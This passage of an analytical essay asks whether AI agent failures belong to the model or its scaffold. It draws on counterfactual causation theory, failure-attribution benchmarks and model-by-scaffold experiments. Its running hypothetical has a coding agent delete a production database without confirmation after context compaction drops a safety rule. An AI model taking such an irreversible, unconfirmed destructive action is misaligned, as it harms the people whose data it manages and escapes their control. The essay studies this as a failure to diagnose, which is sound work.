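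Counterfactual reasoning can therefore rule out a component that would have caused the same harm only if the actual cause had not. This counts in favour of the rival view, since a careful investigation sometimes has good reason to narrow the list of possible causes. In this example, though, the scaffold is still a cause in another way, because the command needed a token that permitted it.

The same device can single out one of the two lost-rule faults. Suppose one engineer models the agent's attempts to read the rule. She adds a variable E for "the agent opened the file and found it empty", which happens only if the reference survives and the file is empty. The rule is then missing if C1 ∨ E. In the actual run E was 0, because the agent had no reference and never opened the file. If E is held at 0 and the reference is restored, the database survives under her equations. So C1 is a cause and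 C2 is not, as with Suzy and Billy.

A colleague instead models what happened to the rule's text. He adds a variable W for "compaction cut the agent off from a rule that was still in the file", which happens only if C1 holds and C2 does not. The rule is then missing if C2 ∨ W holds. In the actual run, W was 0 because the file was empty. If we hold W at 0 and restore the file's contents, the database survives, so C2 now counts as a cause and C1 does not.

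Both engineers describe the system accurately, and their equations predict the same result for every combination of the two faults. They name opposite causes, yet no rerun that switches the faults on or off can favour one account over the other. Freezing E at 0 is artificial, since an agent with a working reference would have opened the file and found it empty, but the treatment of Suzy and Billy is artificial in the same way. Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, yet the analysis still holds fixed that his rock misses. Halpern discusses a forest fire with this structure, started by both lightning and a match. He regards the dependence on added variables as a virtue, because the choice of variables reflects what the person asking cares about. Accepting that defence here means accepting that the answer depends on the person asking.

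### Without this model, compared with what?

Each of these tests requires the investigator to take something away and see what follows. So far the invented case has made this easy, because "without M" simply meant that the model stopped to ask. In practice, people blame a particular product, and "without this model" has no meaning until they name a replacement. Different replacements give different verdicts:

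- A more cautious model reads the same context, is unsure about the database and asks. The database survives, so the original model is a but-for cause.
- A weaker model that is just as willing to go ahead when unsure sends the same command. The database is lost, so the original model is not a but-for cause.
- An even weaker model cannot write a valid command. The database survives, but only because this model could not have done the job at all.
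- With no model, nothing proposes a deletion and the database survives. This comparison makes the model a cause of every failure by every agent.

The same holds for the scaffold. If the replacement keeps the rule through compaction, or runs commands where they cannot reach production, the database survives. The database is still lost if the replacement compacts conversations the same way and uses the same token without asking for confirmation. With no scaffold, the model only produces text, so nothing is deleted. Comparing each component with nothing therefore always makes both count as causes under the but-for test.

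The Halpern-Pearl definition makes this choice explicit, because the investigator must list the values that each variable can take before applying it. AC2 then requires only that *some* alternative value prevent the failure. If the variable for the model ranges over the three models that the company could have bought that month, and all three would have deleted the database, the model is not a but-for cause. If the investigator adds a fourth, more cautious model that would not have deleted it, the model becomes a but-for cause, although nothing about the run has changed.

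Mackie reached a similar conclusion without equations. He held that "X caused the failure" is usually short for "X caused it in relation to a certain field", where the field is the range of cases within which X is supposed to make the difference. For example, exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not.

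The database case works the same way. If we ask why the agent deleted the production database today after behaving well all month, the answer is the lost rule, since the model and the token hadn't changed. We could instead ask why this model deleted the database when others given the same shortened context would have asked first. The lost rule can't explain that difference, because every model in the comparison lacks it, so the answer is M. A scaffold engineer who compares today with yesterday and a buyer who compares models can therefore both be correct, even though they will seem to disagree.

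Investigators who have chosen a replacement model must also decide when to swap it in. If the cautious model takes over just before the deletion, it receives the same context and asks before deleting. If it runs the whole session, it may work in a different order, fill the context more slowly and never trigger compaction. The database then survives, but possibly for reasons unrelated to caution. Lewis's theory favours the late swap, since he thought the closest alternative world normally matches ours until just before the event in question. The late swap is also more practical, because investigators have a record of the context at that point but can only guess at the session another model would have produced. But they cannot use a late swap to detect a disposition that did its damage earlier, such as a habit of printing long files that filled the context window.

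Lewis held that similarity between possible worlds is vague, that this vagueness affects causation itself, and that no correct analysis could deny this. The vagueness hardly matters with two accurate barometers and one change in air pressure, but it matters a good deal when replacing a language model, because there are many possible replacements and none is obviously the most similar.

### When the same context gives different results

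Suppose an investigator reruns the exact context from just before the deletion many times. Because its output is partly random, the model stops to ask in four runs out of ten and deletes the database in the other six. Even with nothing changed, the answer to "what would have happened?" is therefore a probability.

Such randomness makes single reruns misleading. Even if restoring the rule had no effect, the database would survive 40% of reruns. If the investigator restores the rule and the database survives one rerun, that is only weak evidence that losing the rule was a but-for cause. Three survivals in a row are better evidence, since without any effect they would happen only 0.4³, or about 6%, of the time.

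More reruns improve the estimate, but they can't fully settle whether the rule would have prevented the deletion in the original run. Suppose the model deletes the database in six runs out of ten without the rule and in two out of ten with it. Imagine 100 equally likely random draws, of which 60 lead to deletion without the rule and 20 lead to deletion with it. If those 20 are all among the 60, the rule would have prevented 40 of the 60 deletions, or two thirds. If the 20 are all among the other 40 draws, it would have prevented all 60. Both cases fit the measured rates, so the chance that the rule would have saved the database in the original run is between two thirds and certainty, and no number of ordinary reruns can narrow that range.

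An engineer who controls the random numbers could restore the rule and repeat the run with the same numbers. The result would be definite but arbitrary. Restoring the rule changes the probability of every word, so the same random number may select a different word merely because of how the sampling software orders the vocabulary. Two sampling programs that behave identically on average could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same run.

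The theories handle chance only in part. Lewis limited his analysis to a deterministic world and feared that it could not yet handle every kind of causation in a world that isn't deterministic. Halpern and Pearl keep their equations deterministic and assign probabilities to the background conditions, so each possible draw of those conditions has one definite outcome. *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (Finzi and Lukasiewicz, 2012) connects the Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause with probabilistic causal models. This makes the definition usable for an AI model that behaves randomly, but somebody still has to supply the draw. Luck can never be a cause in this framework, because only variables inside the causal model can be causes.

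Chance does not affect all four conditions equally. A token without permission to delete would have saved the database whatever output the model sampled, so the counterfactual about P has a fixed answer. We can answer the counterfactuals about M and C only with probabilities. The one about A depends on a person, who might have approved the deletion out of habit. An investigator can therefore be more certain about the token than about the model, but that certainty doesn't make the token a greater cause.

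### Can a good causal model settle the matter?

Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims hold only relative to a causal model, and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think people should argue about which model better represents the aspects of the world they want to capture. A defender of the rival view could use this to argue that people disagree about the deleted database because each has a different, half-finished causal model in mind. If they wrote down a good model, specifying the variables, their possible values and the comparisons, the dispute would end.

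Much of this reply is right. Some causal models are wrong, and evidence can show it. In the variant, a causal model that omits the clean-up routine predicts that restoring the reference would have saved the database, and a test would refute that prediction. A clear purpose can also settle which comparison to make. If a company is deciding whether to return to the previous version of its model, that version is the relevant replacement, and the company can use reruns to measure how often it would have deleted the database given the same context.

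But evidence and purpose together don't always determine which causal model to use. In Halpern and Pearl's forest fire example, an investigator who treats oxygen as part of the background cannot count it as a cause of the fire, however accurate the equations are. Likewise, a scaffold team that treats the language model as background will find causes only in the scaffold, while a model developer who treats the scaffold as background will find them only in the model. Each choice makes sense for the team making it, because each team includes what it can change. When several companies are involved, as at PocketOS, they have no shared purpose by which to choose between these causal models. Halpern and Pearl write that it is not always obvious which of two causal models is better.

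Even if everyone agrees on the variables, the replacements and the random draw, these tests don't identify the single root cause that the rival view claims. The agreed equation is D = M ∧ C ∧ P ∧ A, and by every test in this section all four conditions are causes of D. Mackie acknowledged that his analysis does not guarantee a unique cause, and that ordinary talk about causes does not require one. Wright and Puppe trace a stronger view back to Schopenhauer, who held that the cause, strictly speaking, is the entire set of conditions, although people often use the word for the last change that completes the set.

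Anyone who wants a shorter list of causes must do more than ask what would have happened otherwise. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) argues that causality involves more than structural equations, and adds a theory of what normally happens. That theory also bears on why people name one cause and not another. Other approaches grade the causes by degree of responsibility. Either addition may be reasonable.

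The counterfactual theories are therefore well defined once an investigator fixes a causal model, the actual run and the alternatives. The investigator can then ask whether the AI model was a cause, compared with a particular alternative in that context, and get an answer, or at least a probability or a range of probabilities. The same is true of the scaffold. In the deleted-database example, both were causes when compared with a cautious model and a rule-preserving scaffold. An investigator who asks "Was it the model or the scaffold?" is assuming that only one of them can be a cause.

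## What happens when software is asked to find the one faulty step?

Researchers make a similar assumption about the steps of a run when they build software for *automated failure attribution*, which reads the log of a failed run and names one agent and one step as responsible. This would save developers a lot of reading, since some logs have more than a hundred steps. Most of the research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different jobs take turns. Each agent is a model with its own prompt and tools, so developers who know which agent was responsible still don't know whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. But the research does provide evidence on whether a failed run has a single decisive step.

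### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the task and built a benchmark for it called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failed run into a success, which is the but-for test applied to a single step. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Write τ for the original run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the run with step t corrected. Then:

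- Step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.
- If several steps are decisive, the answer is the earliest of them.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a run can contain several decisive errors. Under the second rule, they treat the earliest as the principal cause, a convention that gives each run a single answer.

Whether a step counts as decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the first mistake in any solvable run decisive, even a harmless one, because correcting it also removes every later mistake. If the agents instead carry on from the corrected step as they normally would, a run with two mistakes, each enough to ruin the answer, may have no decisive step, for the same reason that neither of the lost-rule faults, C1 and C2, passed the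 but-for test.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated all of the systems except Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and so on. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of practical questions for AI assistants. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and discussed those until they agreed.

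*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions that the experts followed. If several agents made mistakes, the expert had to choose the agent with the most serious one, and then select that agent's first mistake. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, the expert still had to "decide one single agent". An expert following these instructions can pick a different step from the one that fits the formal definition, which favours an earlier decisive error over a more serious later one. The experts also could not answer that a run had two decisive steps or none, so their labels can't be evidence that every failure has exactly one.

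Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the labelled step. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it judged one step at a time until it reported a mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step worked best for naming the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. All three figures are averages over the two kinds of system, and over prompts with and without the correct answer to the task.

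### How much have the scores improved?

Models released since then do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52.4% of the algorithm-generated runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the longer Magentic-One runs. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, with 66.7% on the algorithm-generated runs and 82.1% on the Magentic-One runs. The samples look small, though. Every Magentic-One score is a multiple of 1/28, so a single run probably changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. *DeFA* (2026), which pools all 184 runs, reports 22% to 27% for step-by-step prompting, and about 60% if answers within three steps of the labelled one count as correct.

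Some of the early failures were errors in keeping track of step numbers. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o named a step number beyond the end of the log in 14% of the Magentic-One runs and 21% of the others. Numbering the steps in the log raised its accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 21%. Adding the experts' instructions to the prompt raised it to 24%, perhaps because GPT-4o then followed the same conventions as the experts for choosing among several mistakes.

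A program can also match the labels without working out what correcting any step would have changed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore compares each method with rules that ignore the content of the log, such as always choosing the last step, and counts only how far the method outperforms the best of these rules. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that, on each benchmark it examined, a predictor that never compares steps with each other could match or beat GPT-4.1.

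Whether the task is well defined also depends on which runs are included. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which trains and tests models on failure attribution, keeps only runs with a single error, which excludes those that may have more than one faulty step. By contrast, according to *DeFA*, Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, accepts more than one answer for some runs.

### When the labels are doubtful

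Ma and colleagues call single-step attribution "often ill-posed". They reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When runs in which Magentic-One had failed a GAIA task, and considered 14 of them uncertain. They found three sources of doubt, which overlap:

- In 9 runs, the agents made several attempts, each with its own possible errors.
- In 5 runs, two agents had both contributed to a mistake, such as an orchestrator that gave a bad instruction and a second agent that handled it badly.
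- In 7 runs, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

One of the 14 runs shows how this happens. The agents had to identify an architecture firm, starting from a picture in a NASA archive. In the first attempt, the web-browsing agent was told to scroll to the bottom of a page but didn't, and the benchmark labels this as the faulty step. In the second attempt, the agents tried a calendar instead. The orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. The third attempt also failed, and a content-filter error ended the fourth.

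Success in any of the four attempts would have completed the task. If E1 to E4 stand for whatever made each attempt fail, the failure is F = E1 ∧ E2 ∧ E3 ∧ E4, which has the same form as the equation for the deleted database. All four pass the but-for test, and only the convention of choosing the earliest error singles out E1.

The models' accuracy differed sharply between the two groups of labels:

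| Model | 14 uncertain cases | 15 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% |

A sentence in the paper's appendix describes the opposite pattern, but it conflicts with these figures and with the conclusion Ma and colleagues draw from them. The numbers are also small. With three attempts per case, GPT-5's 7% is three matches in 42. Ma and colleagues examined the labels after comparing them with the models' answers, and if those answers influenced which labels they doubted, part of the gap comes from that selection.

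In five of the 15 cases they accepted, the labelled step is the point at which a content filter stopped the model with an error. The filter seems to be the single right answer for these runs, but the benchmark's format requires the name of an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an agent is "sometimes the wrong causal unit".

### Editing a step and running it again

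Labels based on reading a log are predictions about what a correction would have done. Ma and colleagues built DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", to test such predictions:

1. A language model divides the log into attempts, each of which begins with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it proposes a faulty step and a reason.
3. It writes an edit, which changes either the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent.
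4. The software restores the state just before the suspected step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the edit at least twice but made little or no progress. If they made some progress without succeeding, it is partially validated. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive because the agents didn't carry out the edit.

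After the edits, 17.6% of reruns succeeded on the tasks from Who&When and 27.5% on a set of easier GAIA tasks. On mathematics problems in a different agent framework, 49% succeeded. These are percentages of reruns, so the share of failed tasks that DoVer rescued may differ. Ma and colleagues tested 234 edits on the Magentic-One tasks. Of these, 49 validated the hypothesis, 16 partially validated it, 46 refuted it, and 123, more than half, were inconclusive.

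A successful rerun is evidence that the edit was enough to rescue the run from that point, but not that the edited step caused the failure, because an edit can do more than undo a mistake. In the search for the architects, DoVer replaced aimless scrolling with a keyword search limited to the right week, and the agents found the answer. The new strategy might have rescued the run whether the original fault lay in the orchestrator's plan or in how the browsing agent carried it out. Ma and colleagues allow changes of plan that "route around the identified failure". The model that writes the edits also sees the correct answer. Its prompt forbids it to reveal that answer, but its edits could still steer the agents towards it.

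Chance could also explain some of the recoveries. Ma and colleagues report no control reruns that restored the same state and left the step unedited. If an unedited rerun would succeed 20% of the time, a useless edit would still succeed in at least two of three reruns about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). At 30%, the figure is about 22%. For comparison, DoVer validated between 15% and 35% of its hypotheses, depending on the set of tasks.

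The mathematics result is the most vulnerable to this problem. The agents solved 2,186 of the 2,400 problems on the first try, and some of the 214 failures may have been bad luck that a plain rerun would have fixed. Ma and colleagues tested two simpler methods on 26 failed GAIA tasks. In both, the model criticised its final answer and then tried to improve it, but neither method solved any of the tasks. This is some evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. However, both methods started from the end of the failed run, with all its mistakes still in the context, so the tests don't show what would have happened if the agents had continued from an earlier point.

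Failed repairs also need careful interpretation. If an engineer repaired only C1, then only C2, the database would be lost both times. Replay would therefore refute both hypotheses, even though the two faults together kept the rule from the model.

Some of DoVer's inconclusive cases also needed more than one change. In one, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down by a single page. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive with the old tools. It is unclear whether the better tools would have been enough on their own, because Ma and colleagues don't report results for them without the edits.

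In the original deleted-database example, replay would validate at least two hypotheses about the decisive step, one about the lost rule and one about the deletion command, and would give no reason to prefer either. Ma and colleagues also found that, in real runs, several different edits could each repair the same failure, which is their main reason for calling the task ill-posed.

Replay also requires software that can restore the whole state of the system at any step, which an ordinary log of messages doesn't allow. Adding this ability to the second framework took about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's time. DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, so it can't test what a narrower access token or a different model would have changed.

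### Other definitions of the faulty step

Some researchers have responded by accepting several answers. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts independently read 289 failed runs. They marked every step they thought had led to the failure and gave a reason and a better action for each. Of the steps marked by anyone, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the other 56.1%. Analysts can disagree like this because they have different expectations. For example, one who expects the agents to search the web first will fault them for starting with code, which another considers reasonable.

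Their benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. It combines several of a model's answers into another ranking and scores the model by how closely that ranking matches the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-crafted system and 0.79 on the automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that the poor results of 2025 came from the design of the benchmarks rather than weak models. Their results are only loosely comparable with the 2025 ones, because they tested newer models and because their ranking score gives partial credit, while exact-match scoring does not.

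Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, drop the requirement that correcting a step would have rescued the run. They attribute a failure to a step if the step was wrong given what came before, nothing later corrected it, and it contributed to the failure. They argue that failures in complex tasks often arise from several compounding errors, and that annotators have no perfect replacement action to consult and cannot regenerate the rest of the run. Their definition covers runs that no single correction would have rescued. But it relies on the notion it needs to explain, that of contributing to a failure, so annotators still have to decide what "contributed" means.

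The software OAT learns the usual course of a run from 100 successful examples and flags steps that depart from it. This costs much less than having a large model read each log, but OAT can flag harmless steps and miss damaging ones that look ordinary.

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, which still picks a single step, but looks for the first error from which the run cannot recover. It turns tool specifications and company policies into checks and applies them to each step. A language model then uses the list of violations to identify the critical step and assign the cause to one of nine categories. On 115 labelled failures, AgentRx was 23.6 percentage points more accurate than prompting alone at locating the step and 22.9 points more accurate at identifying the cause.

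Microsoft gives "Do not delete data without user confirmation" as an example of a policy. AgentRx should flag the deletion in the invented case as a violation if it has this policy, but otherwise it might find no violation in the same log. One of the nine categories covers a safeguard that blocked the agent, but none covers a missing safeguard or an instruction that the scaffold dropped.

Suppose the log of the deleted-database run records both the compaction and the deletion command as steps. The definitions then give different answers:

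| Definition | Answers allowed | Answer for the deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction brings success (Zhang and colleagues) | One | The compaction |
| Every step that an expert faults, ranked by agreement (In and colleagues) | Any number | Probably both, in an order that depends on the experts |
| Every uncorrected error that contributed (Yeh and colleagues) | Any number | The deletion command, and perhaps the compaction |
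| First unrecoverable error (Microsoft) | One | The deletion command |

The two definitions that allow only one answer disagree about whether the scaffold or the model is at fault, which is what people argue over after an incident. One picks the compaction, which belongs to the scaffold, and the other picks the deletion, which the model proposed. Researchers can switch between the definitions without noticing. For example, *CoEvo-RSI* describes the task in Who&When as finding the step at which failure becomes unrecoverable, but Who&When uses the other definition.

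Neither the access token nor the missing confirmation step can be the faulty step under any of the four definitions, because neither is a step in the run. Searching for the faulty step therefore tends to miss permissions and absent safeguards, even as the search becomes more accurate.

The log can also make the model look worse than it was. Since the full log still contains the developer's rule, a reader may take the deletion for disobedience. But the model received only the shortened context, which no longer included the rule, so the deletion was careless but not disobedient. An annotator who asks whether a step was "erroneous given what came before" has to decide whether "what came before" means the full log or only what the model received.

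### When the form has room for one cause

An output format can impose uniqueness even if nobody intends to claim it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Harness*, describe a system that alternately improves an agent's scaffold and trains its model. A language model called HarnessCritic reads each failed run and fills in a record with a single field for the root cause. It must choose from six labels:

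- an ambiguous prompt
- a faulty tool definition
- a missing skill, meaning a reusable routine
- a mismatch in the middleware, the software that controls the loop, the checks and the context
- a memory overflow
- an agent error

The first five labels concern the scaffold. The sixth is for failures that still seem to come from the model after HarnessCritic has inspected the scaffold.

In the case of the deleted database, the lost rule and the missing confirmation step both fit the middleware label. The model's readiness to go ahead when unsure fits "agent error", and the over-broad token has no obvious label. If HarnessCritic chooses middleware, the record omits the model's part. Someone who later counted the labels from hundreds of runs would find every failure assigned to either the scaffold or the model, because the form allows only one label, whatever happened in the runs.

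One useful suggestion per failure is enough for Co-Harness, because it pools suggestions from many failures and keeps an edit only if it reduces the targeted kind of failure without making other behaviour worse. It then changes the model too, by training it on successful runs from the improved scaffold. But its labels don't establish how many causes each failure had.

### Disagreement or several causes?

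Two people may name different steps because one misread the log, because they disagree about how the agents should have approached the task, or because correcting either step would have rescued the run. Only the last reason means that the failure has several causes in the sense that matters for the thesis.

The MP-Bench figures mainly show that experts disagree. An expert who thought several steps had caused a failure could mark them all. When only one expert in three marked a step, the other two either missed it or judged it acceptable, and someone may have been wrong. In and colleagues also found that a model names different steps when asked repeatedly, which they take as further evidence that failures have no single root cause. But random variation in the model's output would produce the same effect even if the question had one correct answer. They recommend combining the answers of several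 models, whereas *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that combining automated readers does not by itself make attribution reliable.

Ma and colleagues' review is better evidence that some failures have several causes. Seven of their 14 uncertain cases have a doubtful label, which could be annotator error, but their notes suggest that six of those seven runs also involved several attempts or a mistake shared between agents.

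Agreement among experts wouldn't prove that a failure had one cause. The experts behind Who&When reached a consensus on every run, but their instructions were to choose one agent and one step. Experts would agree perfectly even on a run with five decisive errors if they all chose the earliest one.

Replay could help separate these possibilities. Suppose one expert blames step 12 and another blames step 30. An engineer could correct each step separately, then both together, and rerun each version many times alongside unedited controls. If only the correction at step 12 raises the success rate, the expert who chose step 30 was probably mistaken, unless the edit there was a poor one. If the run succeeds only when the engineer corrects both steps, neither step was decisive by itself. If either correction is enough, both steps were decisive, and the experts could agree on the result of every rerun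 but still name different steps.

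## How much does a model's failure rate depend on its scaffold?

To compare models and scaffolds, researchers can run every chosen model in every chosen scaffold on the same tasks. This crossed experiment measures failure rates, so it can show whether one model is more reliable than another in all of those scaffolds or only in some. Correcting a step and replaying the run can't show this, because the model and scaffold stay the same. The crossed experiment doesn't explain why a particular run failed.

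Suppose two models both fail less often in scaffold B than in scaffold A. If both improve by the same amount, an engineer can describe the scaffold's effect without mentioning the model. If one improves much more than the other, the effect of changing one component depends on the other component, which is called an interaction. The scaffold's average effect over both models, called its main effect, may then describe neither of them well. A large enough interaction can reverse the ranking, so that the better model in A is the worse one in B.

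### Four models in four scaffolds

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues ran four models in four scaffolds: Codex CLI, OpenCode, Pi CLI and DeepAgents. Each configuration attempted every task four times, on six benchmarks ranging from code repair to simulated office work. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, missed two benchmarks because it can't process images. The experiment produced 52,168 runs, including those from two extra systems and some stress tests.

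Every configuration had the same tasks, tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions, while each scaffold kept its own prompts, context management and control loop. The experiment therefore compares whole scaffolds and can't show which part of a scaffold caused the difference.

One benchmark, SWE-bench-45, consists of 45 repairs to Python projects, each of which should take an experienced developer at least an hour. The models solved the following percentages of their 180 runs:

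| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Pi CLI | DeepAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.11 | 32.22 | 35.56 | 31.11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.56 | 62.78 | 52.22 | 31.11 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 10.56 | 48.89 | 42.22 | 15.56 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.67 | 22.22 | 25.00 | 15.00 |

A buyer comparing DeepSeek with MiniMax would choose DeepSeek if the test used Codex CLI and MiniMax if it used OpenCode. DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI, 65 solved runs to 55, is small and could be luck. Zhang and colleagues found that chance could explain a five-point difference between two other systems on the same 45 tasks. But whichever model is really ahead in Codex CLI, the scaffold's effect still depends on the model, because moving from Codex CLI to OpenCode raised MiniMax's score by 32 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 4.

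Kimi and DeepSeek show a clearer reversal. Kimi leads DeepSeek by 17 points in OpenCode but trails it by 26 in Codex CLI. This reversal is visible without splitting the scores into a model effect, a scaffold effect and an interaction.

Many of the failed runs never produced a repair that the grading software could test. Zhang and colleagues call a run a valid completion if it ends normally and produces output that can be graded, whether right or wrong. Kimi validly completed 95% of its runs in OpenCode but only 39% in Codex CLI. Qwen completed 98% of its runs in Codex CLI, so the problem lies in the combination of Kimi and Codex CLI.

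### Kimi's office work

Kimi's results vary even more on ClawMark, a set of 100 office tasks that each last several simulated working days. An agent can earn partial credit, and scores run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Pi CLI | DeepAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 58.49 | 69.62 | 62.58 | 54.78 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 11.96 | 70.36 | 11.93 | 58.65 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.21 | 63.62 | 52.61 | 52.71 |

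Kimi has the best score in the table and also the two worst, in Codex CLI and Pi CLI. Bad luck can't explain the low scores, because even the best of Kimi's four attempts at each task averaged only about 12 in those two scaffolds. The runs didn't break off early either, since Kimi completed 100% of them in Codex CLI and 99.25% in Pi CLI. On SWE-bench-45, most of Kimi's runs in Codex CLI produced nothing gradable, but on this benchmark they all ended normally and achieved little.

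To look for a cause of Kimi's low scores, Zhang and colleagues counted runs in which the model's reasoning included a plan to act but the response contained neither a tool call nor visible text. This happened in 40.5% of runs in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI and none in the other two scaffolds. These responses don't account for the scores, although the two seem to follow the same pattern across scaffolds. Within Pi CLI and within Codex CLI, runs with such a response scored less than 1.3 points lower than runs without one. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that success in these two scaffolds depends more on how consistently the model follows the expected action format, but the reason for Kimi's low scores remains unclear.

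Whether the model or the scaffold made the difference here depends on the replacement:

- If Qwen replaces Kimi in Codex CLI, the score rises from 12 to 61.
- If OpenCode replaces Codex CLI and Kimi stays, it rises from 12 to 70.
- If Pi CLI replaces Codex CLI and Kimi stays, it remains at 12.

A reader would blame the model after seeing only the first comparison, or the scaffold after seeing only the second. The third comparison seems to rule out the scaffold as the cause, although Pi CLI may have the same weakness as Codex CLI.

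This may be a compatibility bug that a few lines of code might fix. But the same code works well with MiniMax and Qwen, so the bug, if it is one, does harm only with certain models. To blame the scaffold, an engineer would need evidence beyond the scores that Kimi's output was valid and that the scaffold mishandled it, as with the backticks in Gemini-CLI.

Kimi works well in Pi CLI on some other tasks. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark of 30 tasks in which agents produce files with the help of reusable skills, Kimi scored 96 in Pi CLI, its best result in any of the four scaffolds. The failure therefore depended on the kind of task as well as on the model and the scaffold.

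### Where the scaffold matters most

One way to measure how much a model depends on its scaffold is to subtract its score in the worst scaffold from its score in the best. The results of Zhang and colleagues give these gaps, in points:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | MiniMax | Kimi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 | 5 | 32 | 38 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 8 | 18 | 13 | 3 |
| VitaBench | 11 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
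| LOCA-Bench | 30 | 74 | 46 | 28 |
| ClawMark | – | 15 | 58 | 11 |
| AgentSkillOS | – | 57 | 40 | 20 |

The gaps slightly exaggerate the scaffold's influence, because even four identical scaffolds would produce slightly different scores by chance. Chance alone may explain the smallest gaps, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points or more.

The gaps are smallest overall on VitaBench, where agents handle requests such as deliveries and travel bookings. Zhang and colleagues switched off the scaffolds' own tools here, so every agent could act only through the same set of service functions. Nearly all runs ended normally. Scaffolds plausibly matter less when they have less to do, though VitaBench also differs from the other benchmarks in other ways.

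LOCA-Bench has the largest gaps between scaffolds for three of the four models. Its tasks require an agent to keep track of a very long context and leave several applications in exactly the right state. All four models did best in Codex CLI, but their ranking changed with the scaffold. MiniMax came first in Codex CLI and DeepAgents, DeepSeek in OpenCode, and Kimi in Pi CLI. Time limits seem to explain part of the gaps. Kimi had 300 runs in each scaffold, and 235 ended in a timeout or something similar in DeepAgents, 154 in Pi CLI, 120 in OpenCode and none in Codex CLI. With more time, the gaps might have been smaller.

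Other results suggest that some scaffolds are better than others regardless of the model. For three of the models, Zhang and colleagues calculated each scaffold's result as a percentage of that model's best result on each benchmark, counting only valid completions. Averaged over models and benchmarks, OpenCode reached 87%, Pi CLI 77%, Codex CLI 74% and DeepAgents 64%. Someone who chose a scaffold for one of these models based on the results of the other two would always have picked OpenCode, which was the best choice for MiniMax and Kimi and less than three points short of the best for Qwen.

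A team that must choose one scaffold for a new model can reasonably rely on averages, but they predict particular kinds of failure poorly. OpenCode has the best average, yet MiniMax solved only 21% of LOCA-Bench runs in OpenCode, compared with 87% in Codex CLI.

### Small averages and large effects

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reached a conclusion that at first seems to contradict these results, namely that the type of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes. The experiment measured safety and not success at long tasks. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, which tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. The models answered in four ways:

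- **Direct:** a single call to the model.
- **ReAct:** a loop in which the model reasons and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- **Multi-agent:** the same model, with different instructions, criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers.

Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within two points as negligible, and ReAct and multi-agent met that standard. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, was also the main model used to build the test software, so the software could have favoured it. Without Opus, the loss from map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6.

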